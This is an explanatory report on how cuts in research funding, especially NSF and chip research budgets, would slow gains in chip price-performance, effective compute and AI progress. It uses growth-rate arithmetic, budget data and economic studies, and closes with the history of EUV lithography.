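# How Cuts in Research Spending Would Slow Computing Hardware and AI

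## What drives progress in computing hardware and AI, and who pays for it

Computing hardware improves when a chip does more calculation for the same money. Artificial intelligence improves when a system can do something earlier systems could not, or does the same thing with less calculation. Both kinds of progress come from research and development, which governments, chip makers, AI companies and investors pay for. If one of them spends less for years, chips and AI should improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on which part of the system loses funding and how much that part contributed to progress.

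Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. A company sets these numbers by running the network over huge amounts of text and other data. This process is called training, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is called training compute. More training compute has fairly reliably produced more capable systems, so researchers also use it to measure other kinds of progress.

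### Effective compute

Suppose someone finds a better training method, and a company can now reach with one unit of compute a level of ability that used to take three. The method has tripled what the company's compute is worth. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, sets out the usual bookkeeping in a February 2026 newsletter: effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this kind of gain. Actual training compute, in turn, is the money spent on training multiplied by the calculation each dollar buys. So:

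effective compute = spending × chip price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

The terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in logarithms. A tenfold rise counts as 1 (one order of magnitude), a fivefold rise as about 0.7, and a doubling as about 0.3.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with figures as of early November, supplies most of the current rates. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5× per year. AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together, the growth in cost and in performance per dollar implies that compute grows 5.2× per year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the 5× that Epoch measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76 percent of the growth in training compute and better chips for 24 percent.

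Training compute would lose about a quarter of its growth if chips stopped improving while spending kept growing at the same rate, and about three quarters if spending stopped growing instead.

The estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year is reasonable but approximate. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, across 24 chip models. The 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts the chips' share of compute growth between 20 and 29 percent. That share also combines trends from different periods, since the spending trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. A longer comparison in the same data supports the estimate. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100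 of 2016, which is also 49 percent a year over nine years.

The gains are less steady than an annual average suggests, though. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A cut in chip research would probably lead to a late or disappointing generation of chips rather than slightly smaller gains every year. Price-performance also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If Nvidia halved its margin, price-performance would jump without any advance in the technology.

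The algorithmic term is much harder to estimate. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about 3× per year between 2012 and 2023, and that figure has been widely used. Ho's best guess is now 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× for models released between 2023 and 2025. Hans Gundlach estimates about 1.6× in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

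These people are not all measuring the same thing. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, and so counted better data and the extra training that companies add at the end. Gundlach held the data and the size of the model fixed, which removes much of what Ho thinks is doing the work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks instead at the cost of running finished models and attributes to algorithms an efficiency gain of about 3× per year. The choice of estimate changes the whole picture, as these calculations from the Epoch growth rates show (shares are rounded):

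| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Share from money | Share from better chips | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 8× | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 16× | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 52× | 32% | 10% | 58% |

Better chips come last in every row. That result is sturdier than any single number in the table.

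Cutting one term in the formula also affects the others, which the formula doesn't show. Ho discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, puts the advantage above 20,000 times. If a good part of algorithmic progress works like this, a company that stops scaling up its compute also stops getting the gains that appear only at larger scale. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. Money therefore matters more than its column in the table indicates, but nobody has measured well how much more.

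The small share for chips also reflects an unusual period. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reconstructs the stock of computing power in the United States over several decades and attributes almost all of its growth to the falling price of calculation, with investment rising only modestly. Even now, chips contribute a larger share outside the largest training runs. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× per year. With price-performance up 49 percent a year, better chips supply about 44 percent of that growth. No company can multiply its training budget by 3.5 every year for long. As spending growth slows, chip progress will make up more of the remaining growth, so a loss of chip research that seems minor over three years could have serious effects over fifteen.

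### The funding chain

A new idea in chip technology usually passes through several kinds of organisation before it reaches an AI company. It often begins in a university or public laboratory. In the late 1990s, Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the chip like a fin and leaks less current. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the work. Intel brought the design into mass production more than a decade later. Governments fund most of this early research, in the US through DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Few companies would pay for it, because the result may be useless, and competitors can also benefit if it is useful.

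Equipment makers turn such knowledge into machines. The best known is ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan buys those machines and makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory that now accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon put the finished chips into data centres. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that capacity, while Google does nearly everything itself, from chip design to AI models.

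Outside the universities, each company in the supply chain pays for research mainly from sales to the next. Cloud companies' orders fund Nvidia's research, orders from Nvidia and other chip designers fund TSMC's, and orders from TSMC and its rivals fund ASML's. Occasionally customers fund a supplier's research directly. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research because they needed machines that did not yet exist. The money at the end of the chain comes from the AI companies' own customers, investors and lenders. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. Some of that is borrowed, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out.

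Public money thus enters through university research, while private money enters through AI companies. When a government cuts its research budget, university groups lose grants while Nvidia's laboratories carry on as before, perhaps for many years. When investors lose interest in AI, AI companies lose funding almost at once, and cancelled orders then pass the loss back along the supply chain to TSMC and ASML.

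### Research spending and capital spending

Research budgets are separate from the much larger capital spending in headlines about AI. Capital spending buys things that last, such as factories, servers and buildings, while research spending pays for finding things out. The 2024 annual reports of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia show that the two can differ a lot within one company (Nvidia's year ended in January 2025). The chip companies' budgets have grown since. Nvidia spent slightly more on research in the first nine months of its next financial year than in the whole year shown here.

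| Company | Period | Research and development | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2024 | €4.3 billion | €2.1 billion |
| TSMC | 2024 | $6.4 billion | $29.8 billion |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2025 | $12.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Over $4.4 billion on research compute, plus staff | $0.5 billion |

TSMC's capital spending was nearly five times its research spending, because a chip factory is very expensive even after the research is finished. A new factory produces more of the chips that engineers already know how to make, but does not by itself improve the next generation.

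Anthropic's row needs explaining because partners own most of the data centres the company uses, which keeps its own capital spending low. Its prospectus for a stock market listing, filed in October 2026, put its compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Its capital spending over the same six months was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). When Microsoft or Amazon builds a data centre, it records the cost as capital spending. When Anthropic rents the machines to run experiments, it records the rent as a research expense. Adding up research and capital spending across the industry therefore counts the same servers twice. Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips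 itself, which will move part of its research bill into capital spending without changing the research.

A data centre is capital because it lasts for years and can do many jobs. The same servers can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run experiments overnight. It is also an input to research, since AI researchers can do little without it. Douglas and Verstyuk model this in the standard economic way, treating computing as a stock of capital that researchers must use. Each year's investment adds to the stock in proportion to how much calculation a dollar buys, and depreciation reduces it.

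They estimate that about 0.20 of research output depends on computing, based on what ordinary American research organisations spend on wages. AI companies spend far more on computing relative to staff. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers. At the Chinese company MiniMax, research compute cost about three times as much as staff in the first nine months of that year. Losing compute may therefore hurt research at companies like these more than losing staff.

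How quickly a spending cut hurts depends on how much computing power is already installed. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of today's largest, costs $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch, so an owner short of cash will keep it running and cancel the next one. Data centres near completion will also still open, since a site this large takes about two years to build. But a cut in capital spending stops growth. Chip sales are growing 2.5× per year, so roughly 60 percent of the world's AI computing power arrived in the last twelve months, and a company that skips a year of purchases soon has far less than it had planned on.

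### Timeline forecasts and delay

A timeline forecast assigns probabilities to the dates when AI might reach a defined ability, such as replacing all of a company's human AI researchers. People often quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that ability.

An older model from Epoch AI, first published in 2023, shows how to turn the terms of effective compute into a forecast. Each run of the model draws a random but plausible value for the effective compute needed for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. It also draws growth rates for spending, price-performance and algorithms, and projects all three forward until their product exceeds the requirement. After many runs, the probability of such AI by a given year is the fraction of runs that have met the requirement by then. With its default settings, the model gave a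 10 percent chance by 2025, 50 percent by 2029 and 90 percent by 2084. Forecasters no longer rely on those numbers, but the method is still clear.

Delay means that a milestone arrives later than it would have without the cut. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise, so a forecaster who moves a date back after a disappointing year has not measured a delay in this sense.

A rough calculation illustrates how much a halt in chip progress could delay AI. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 16× per year, including a factor of 3 from algorithmic efficiency. The milestone is then two and a half years away. If chip price-performance stopped improving and nothing else changed, growth would fall to 10.5× per year and the milestone would arrive about five months later. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× per year instead of 3×,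 the delay would be a little over two months. Both delays would double if the milestone needed a million times today's effective compute.

The same cut in research spending can delay a distant AI milestone by years but barely delay a close one, and it has no effect if AI reaches the milestone before the cut affects products. In a forecast, the early dates therefore barely change while the late ones move further out, so the delay at the median can be much smaller than the average delay over all the possible dates.

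## Describing the cut: who cuts, how much and for how long

The five-month delay in the last calculation is based on chip progress stopping altogether. Real cuts are partial, and people describe them loosely. In 2026, the White House wanted to halve the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget, Congress had kept its research funding flat, and the NSF was handing out a fifth less than the year before. To estimate how much research is lost, we have to know which of these numbers to use.

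### Fixing the terms

The effect of a cut depends partly on who makes it, because NSF and Nvidia fund different work. Its size depends on the baseline, which is what spending would have been otherwise. A budget that stays at $100 million for ten years has not been cut in plain dollars. But if prices rise 3 percent a year, it ends up 26 percent below a baseline that keeps pace with prices, and 45 percent below one that grows 3 percent a year after inflation. If researchers' pay rises faster than other prices, the budget covers even fewer researchers.

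The length of a cut matters because research grants usually last longer than annual budgets. The average NSF research grant runs for three years, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), so a single year without new grants would leave about two thirds of the funded groups still working. Ten years of reduced grants would affect nearly everyone, including students who never enter the field.

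Finally, a company might hire the researchers who lost a grant, or another government might fund the same work. The net loss would then be smaller than the cut, though companies rarely publish as much as university groups.

### Three illustrative cuts

The calculations that follow use three examples. They aren't forecasts, and nobody has announced any of them.

| | The public cut | The chip-research freeze | The compute slowdown |
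|---|---|---|---|
| Who cuts | US federal government | Governments and companies worldwide | AI companies |
| What changes | Computing research stays 25% below baseline, after inflation | Research effort on chips stops growing | Growth rate of research compute halves |
| How long | Ten years | Ten years, then growth at the old rate | From January 2027, with no end date |
| Baseline | Fiscal 2024 level, rising with prices | Effort growing at its old rate | Research compute growing at its old rate |

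The public cut lowers spending at once and keeps it low. Over ten years, it removes two and a half years' worth of research funding. For NSF's computing directorate alone, which had $989 million in fiscal 2024, that is about $2.5 billion in 2024 prices.

The chip-research freeze doesn't require anyone to lose a job. If research effort would otherwise have grown 5 percent a year, the freeze removes about 24 percent of the effort expected over the decade, nearly the same share as the public cut removes from computing research. The loss starts small and reaches 39 percent in the tenth year. After the freeze, effort grows only at its old rate, so it stays permanently ten years behind where it would have been.

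In the compute slowdown, the growth rate is halved on the logarithmic scale used for effective compute, so an increase that used to take one year takes two. If research compute had been growing 2.5× per year, it would instead grow about 1.6× per year. After three years, the companies would have about 4 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 16 times. That is 75 percent below the baseline, even though they would be buying more computers every year.

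All three cases assume that nobody makes up the loss. That makes the resulting estimates too high wherever somebody does.

### What Congress gave and what the White House asked for

In fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million, the same as in fiscal 2024, but NSF divided the money very differently. Its six older directorates fund biology, computing, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and the social sciences. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 percent, as Widder (2026) shows in *IMHO*. Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but NSF cut all six by more than that. Widder writes as a longtime advocate for NSF, but his figures come from the agency's own spending plan.

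Computing was cut less than most fields. Widder reports falls of 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 for biology, 22 for the geosciences and 17 for engineering. Applied to those directorates' budgets, these percentages account for roughly $650 million of the $860 million. That leaves about $200 million for computing and for mathematics and physical sciences, which together had about $2.5 billion in 2025. Computing therefore probably lost between 5 and 10 percent. The table shows that estimate alongside exact figures, which come from NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table* for 2024 and the 2026 request, and from the 2027 budget request for the rest.

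| NSF computing directorate | $ million | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, spending plan | 989 | |
| 2025, spending plan | 933 | −6% |
| 2026, White House request | 346 | −65% |
| 2026, spending plan (estimate) | 890–940 | −5 to −10% |
| 2027, White House request | 346 | −65% |

Prices rose by roughly 5 percent between 2024 and 2026, so the computing directorate's funding was probably down 10 to 15 percent after inflation. That is around half the public cut, after two years instead of ten.

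Most of the alarming percentages come from presidents' budget requests, which are only proposals. Congress decides what to spend. In January 2026 it rejected a 57 percent cut to NSF, which Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, takes as evidence that the appropriations committees still defend the agency. The 2027 request again proposes cutting NSF's regular budget, this time by 55 percent from its 2025 plan. NSF would spend 32 percent less on AI and 70 percent less on advanced materials and manufacturing, which includes semiconductors. Under the request, NSF expects it would make 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800.

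Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and current funding runs out on December 11. Senate appropriators have proposed a modest increase for NSF, unlike the House (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The House would cut several agencies, though by far less than the administration wants, according to AIP's science policy news service, *FYI*. A forecaster shouldn't treat the administration's request as an enacted cut, but shouldn't ignore it either, since the White House has asked for the same $346.27 million for computing two years running.

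Authorisations, which are laws that permit spending without providing the money, cause the opposite mistake. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. Measured against the authorisation, NSF appears to have lost about half its budget, although its research account was level that year.

Inflation cuts budgets less visibly. Widder calculates that the 2026 appropriation buys almost exactly what the 2006 one did, and about 14 percent less than the 2020 peak. These figures cover the whole agency, and computing may have fared differently. Still, six years of budgets that fall slightly behind inflation can add up to more than half of the 25 percent public cut.

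### What NSF spent

An appropriation lets an agency spend. Research starts only when the agency commits the money to a grant or contract, which budget officials call obligating it. By mid-September 2026, with two weeks of the fiscal year left, NSF had obligated $6.3 billion, against $8.1 billion a year earlier, as Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*. It had made 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. (Grant counts can mislead on their own, because an agency that pays for every year of a grant in advance makes fewer grants with the same money.)

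Part of the hold-up came from the White House budget office, which releases appropriated money to agencies in stages. In one release document, *Research and Related Activities* on OpenOMB, a site that collects these records, the office required a detailed spending plan for NSF's 2026 research money. Until the plan arrived, NSF could pay salaries and meet legal obligations but little else. A later document on the site lists an estimated $1.7 billion in research money left over at the end of fiscal 2026, or 24 percent of the year's appropriation.

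Congress gives NSF two years to commit research funds, so the agency doesn't lose this money at once. If NSF both starts and ends fiscal 2027 with $1.7 billion left over, it will have spent a full year's budget, and the damage will be a single delay. If the leftover grows each year or expires in September 2027, the delay becomes a cut. In August 2026 NSF announced 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion, which may use up some of the backlog. The awards come out of money Congress has already appropriated, so they don't add to the budget.

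Funding can also be cancelled after Congress approves it. In 2025 President Trump cancelled $234 million for building research facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress had labelled the money emergency funding, but he decided the need was not an emergency.

The averages hide losses in particular fields. Zhang (2026) reports in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that materials science awards fell sharply in 2026 and physics awards fell less. The drop in materials science matters for chips because new transistors and memories often begin with new materials, but it would not show up in figures for the computing directorate alone.

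Agencies also need people to choose and supervise projects. NSF has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. Allsup's *What's left of the federal government's energy innovation staff* (2026) describes how some of the Energy Department staff who manage energy innovation took the government's offer of deferred resignation. The department's activity began to recover in 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) warns that the department will fall short unless it hires more people for the right jobs.

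Office staff are a poor measure of research capacity, though. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so a count of federal employees leaves out most of the scientists there. At Defense Department laboratories such as the Naval Research Laboratory, most scientists are civil servants, so a federal staff cut affects them directly. Counting the researchers who leave and are not replaced gives a better estimate of lost research effort.

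### Money that changes its label

Some of the money NSF cut from computing may still fund computing through another part of the agency. The budget of its newest directorate, Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, rose from $618 million in 2024 to $901 million in 2026. The directorate's projects include test sites for AI and a semiconductor programme in Florida. Its increase equals about a third of what the six older directorates lost, and most of the remaining lost money went to central programmes, support services and polar research. But 41 percent of the new directorate's 2025 budget went, by law, to small businesses, so a university group that loses a grant for basic research on chips can't simply apply there instead.

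New federal money for AI also needs careful counting. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Adding it to those agencies' budgets would therefore count it twice. Kratsios also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion is meant for using AI in other sciences, which may do little to improve AI itself.

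In its 2025 plan, NSF labelled $965 million as AI research. This is slightly more than the computing directorate's entire budget because other directorates also fund AI. Under the 2027 request, AI funding would fall 32 percent, while the computing directorate's budget would fall 63 percent from its 2025 level. A writer who used the wrong figure for "the cut to NSF's AI research" would be off by about a factor of two.

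The CHIPS Act's research programme is harder to classify. Congress provided about $11 billion for chip research at the Commerce Department, separately from the larger subsidies for factories. The department had planned to put much of that money into a National Semiconductor Technology Center run by a non-profit called Natcast. In August 2025 the department ended that arrangement and took back up to $7.4 billion. Later that year it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for chip-printing machines, in return for a stake.

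The department kept the $7.4 billion and could spend it on other chip projects, so the sum is not a measure of lost research. But a stake in one start-up doesn't replace the shared laboratories that Natcast had planned, which would have served many companies and universities. It seems fairest to count the change as a delay of at least a year, plus an unknown loss if the money is spent on production.

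### Public research in other countries

The US government spends a little under $200 billion a year on research and development, about half of it on defence. European Union governments budgeted about €128 billion in total for 2024. The EU's own research programme, Horizon Europe, adds more than €90 billion over seven years. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for the seven years from 2028, but as with an American budget request, the approved amount may differ.

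China's central government budgeted 398 billion yuan (about $55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024. Local governments spend more than the central one. China's totals aren't exactly comparable with other countries', because they include some spending that other countries wouldn't count as research and because researchers cost less to employ in China. China's best-known chip money, the 344 billion yuan national fund launched in 2024, mostly buys stakes in companies, many of which use the money to build factories, so it isn't mainly research spending.

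None of these figures covers computing alone. If the United States pays for a third of the world's public computing research, and researchers everywhere can use one another's results, the public cut would remove about 8 percent of the world total. Chinese spending would make up for an American cut only if China spent more because of it, for example by hiring the scientists whom American laboratories let go. Most of the growth in China's budget would have happened anyway, so it already belongs in the baseline.

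## Estimating what a cut in public research removes, and when it is felt

If the cut removed about 8 percent of the world's public computing research, no chip maker or AI company would notice right away. Industry's eventual loss depends on how public research reaches it and whether companies would pay for the same work themselves.

### How public research reaches industry

Publication is the easiest route to trace. Clancy's *More Science Leads to More Innovation* reports that about a quarter of patents in 2018 directly cited scientific papers. Anyone, including competitors, can use a published result.

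Public research also passes knowledge to industry through people. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, analyses university payroll records in which only 16 percent of the people working on research grants were faculty, while 43 percent were graduate students, postdocs or research scientists, many of whom later work in industry. A grant for an unsuccessful transistor design may therefore still produce an engineer whom TSMC or Nvidia wants to hire.

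Public money also pays for equipment that no single user could justify buying. The Dallas Fed gives the particle accelerators at the national laboratories as an example. One of them, the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, produces intense short-wavelength light, which chip companies used to test mirrors and light-sensitive coatings years before they could buy a suitable light source.

Finally, governments buy new technology while it is still too expensive for anyone else. In 1962 the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third and the average price to just over $2. The public cut does not include government purchases, so it would narrow the other routes but not this one.

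### What happens to researchers who lose grants

In 2004 DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. To measure the effect of cuts like this, Babina and colleagues had to account for the possibility that governments cut fields that are running out of ideas, where output would have fallen anyway.

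They therefore looked for federal programmes whose funding fell at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered, a pattern that suggests politics or a budget squeeze caused the drop. They found 61 between 2001 and 2017, and compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had depended on these programmes with 16,700 who had depended on steadier ones. Before the cuts, the two groups' federal funding had moved in parallel.

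The programmes lost about half their funding on average and recovered it within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed about 28 percent lower. The researchers also became about 30 percent less likely to work at a university. They published 15 percent fewer papers, and the drop was mostly in more basic and more cited work. Their chance of starting or joining a high-tech startup fell by around 80 percent, from only 0.23 percent a year.

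Patenting roughly doubled after the cuts, but the extra patents drew fewer citations and were more likely to be owned by companies, so a patent count alone would wrongly suggest that the cuts succeeded. Babina and colleagues attribute these differences to funding contracts. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish or start a company, while a corporate sponsor normally claims rights to whatever they invent.

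The sample includes computer science departments, but the publication figures come from a biomedical database, so applying the 15 percent figure to computing means extrapolating from biomedicine. The estimate is noisy even in biomedicine. The researchers' total funding fell 14 percent, so papers fell roughly in proportion to funding.

An agency might hope to do better than that by dropping only its weakest projects. Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tested this idea in 2025 on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used 27 years of reviewers' scores to identify the grants that a 40 percent smaller budget would have eliminated. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved this century.

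Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that 286 of 557 drugs, or 51 percent, have patents citing research funded by grants that would have been lost. This is the figure most people quote, but it is weak evidence of loss because a patent can cite dozens of papers, and the drug might have been developed without any particular one of them.

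The smaller counts are more informative. Forty drugs have a patent that directly acknowledges NIH money, and for 14 of them (35 percent), the patent acknowledges a grant that the cut would have eliminated. That share is close to what one would expect if reviewers' scores didn't predict which projects lead to drugs. So an agency with 40 percent less money probably couldn't have protected the useful research by cutting the projects that reviewers scored worst.

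Nobody has done the same exercise for computing. It would be harder because an AI chip draws on thousands of patents, compared with a handful for a drug, and has no approval date. But reviewers of chip research are unlikely to be much better than reviewers of drug research at predicting which projects will prove most valuable, so it is reasonable to assume that a 25 percent cut removes about 25 percent of the value.

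### Losses outside the laboratory

Counting only what grant recipients produce misses most of the effect of public research funding. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studies Energy Department grants to small firms. Such firms work in fields where development is slow and private finance is hard to get (Cohen, 2026, *America's Seed Fund*). Some states add money to the federal awards that local firms win, so two technologies can receive different amounts only because their winners are in different states. Myers and Lanahan used those differences to isolate the effect of funding.

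They also matched the wording of grant topics to patent classes, a method that the National Academies adopted in their review of the programme. This let them count patents by firms that had never received a grant or cited anyone who had. For every patent by a recipient, other inventors produced three more, many in quite different technologies. About 40 percent of these spillovers went abroad.

If chip research works the same way as research at energy start-ups, counting only the patents lost by unfunded groups would capture just a quarter of the total loss. But university chip laboratories differ from energy start-ups, and a patent count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new kind of transistor.

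In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) measured the effect of government R&D on the whole American economy. They examined congressional appropriations since the Second World War for the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, NIH and NSF. They used the record of why Congress acted to separate changes unrelated to the state of the economy or technology from the rest. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

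Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when a rise in non-defence funding added 1 percent to the government's stock of research, business productivity (output that extra labour and capital can't explain) eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain came from roads, schools and other public building that expanded at the same time. After removing that part, they put the gain at 0.11 percent, and they estimate that each dollar of non-defence research returned 140 to 210 percent a year to the economy.

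Their result is the best available evidence on lags, but it doesn't separate computing from everything else. NASA accounts for the largest changes in the data, many of them during the space race. When NASA is excluded, the estimated effect is about the same size and arrives somewhat sooner, but the estimate is much less certain.

Defence research, which paid for a good deal of early computing, had no detectable long-run effect on productivity. Secrecy may explain some of this result. Martinez, who follows government-funded patents by agency, similarly finds that patents backed by NIH and NSF have the strongest links to later productivity and those backed by the Defense Department have the weakest. A cut at NSF may therefore do more damage per dollar than one at the Pentagon, although the average for all defence research may not apply to DARPA, given its record in computing.

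### Whether companies fill the gap

Economists have argued for decades over whether public money attracts private research (crowding in) or replaces it (crowding out). A one-dollar cut in public funding removes more than a dollar of total research if there is crowding in, and less if there is crowding out.

There are good reasons to expect private research to replace public research that is cut. Officials like to fund projects that succeed, and a project likely to succeed could often have found private money. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle*, a critique from 2000, complained that federal rules on small-business grants did not encourage managers to fund commercially marginal projects, where public money would make the most difference. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so if the government hires more of them, companies may have to pay more for the rest. A cut would release people whom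 companies want to hire.

That would fit AI quite well now, since a student who loses a university place in machine learning may find a company job within weeks.

Babina and colleagues did find some replacement. Private funding rose 29 percent after the cuts in fields that received any. Federal money had made up 80 percent of the average researcher's funding, so a 28 percent fall should have reduced the total by about 22 percent. The total actually fell by 14 percent, which suggests that other sources made up a little over a third of the loss. (These are averages over very unequal budgets, so the fraction is rough.)

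The main evidence for crowding in comes from defence. Military research budgets rise and fall with wars and threats, whatever the prospects of a given industry, so they make a useful natural experiment. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses them to study industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry rose 10 percent, private research in that industry rose 5 to 6 percent. Private research in the same industry abroad also rose.

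These findings conflict less than they appear to. A company that takes over a professor's lost grant may be moving money from its own laboratory or from another university, and Babina and colleagues would see only the money the professor receives. Moretti and colleagues measured the whole industry, but much defence research is contract work inside companies. A firm has more reason to add its own money when it holds a contract to develop a radar chip than when a university wins a grant to study new materials.

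The economy-wide figures from Fieldhouse and Mertens seem the best guide to the effect of a cut to civilian research. They found that the private research stock rose by at most 20 cents for each extra federal dollar of non-defence research. For each extra dollar of defence research, the private stock rose by as much as 85 cents within about five years but then fell below its starting path by a similar amount, so a study covering only the first five years would have found strong crowding in.

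Their estimates combine increases and cuts, and a cut may not have exactly the opposite effect of an increase. Babina and colleagues found that, for university researchers, sudden increases did have roughly the opposite effects of cuts, though the results were noisier. Each dollar cut from public research, then, probably reduces total research spending by between 60 cents and $1.20. The reduction would be 60 cents if companies replaced about 40 percent of the lost money, and $1.20 if they instead withdrew another 20 cents of their own.

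### The long road to extreme ultraviolet light

Chip makers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon that has a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths. For years the best machines used light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so engineers had to replace the lenses with extremely smooth mirrors, put everything in a vacuum and invent a bright enough lamp.

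| Date | Step | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita reports the first images in Japan | The telephone company NTT |
| 1988 | Bell Labs and Lawrence Livermore researchers publish designs | AT&T and the US government |
| Early 1990s | US national laboratories develop mirrors, coatings and light sources | Mostly the US government |
| 1997 | Intel, AMD and Motorola form a consortium, EUV LLC, to continue the laboratories' work | The companies, about $250 million over three years |
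| 1999 | ASML joins the American programme | ASML and its partners |
| 2006 | ASML delivers demonstration machines to research centres in Belgium and New York | ASML, the centres and their backers |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first pre-production machine to a chip maker | ASML and the customer |
| 2012 | Intel, TSMC and Samsung agree to fund ASML's research | The three companies, €1.38 billion |
| 2018–2019 | Samsung and then TSMC begin volume production | The chip makers |

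EUV lithography took about 33 years to get from the first images to volume production at TSMC, and about 22 from the founding of the consortium. ASML alone spent more than €6 billion on EUV research during that time. Weak light sources caused much of the delay. Around 2010 they delivered about 10 watts, when production needed about 250.

This is an extreme case. The FinFET took little more than a decade because chip makers could build it with modified versions of machines they already had. Looking only at successful technologies also makes public research seem more productive than it is. The US government spent heavily on X-ray lithography in the same period, but no chip maker adopted it for mass production.

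The Energy Department withdrew its support for the work in 1996, and the laboratories' teams might have broken up if Intel hadn't stepped in. Companies more than replaced the public money, but by then the laboratories had shown that the mirrors could work, and Intel could see that its existing light sources would eventually reach their limits. Three competitors would probably not have put $250 million into the idea in 1988.

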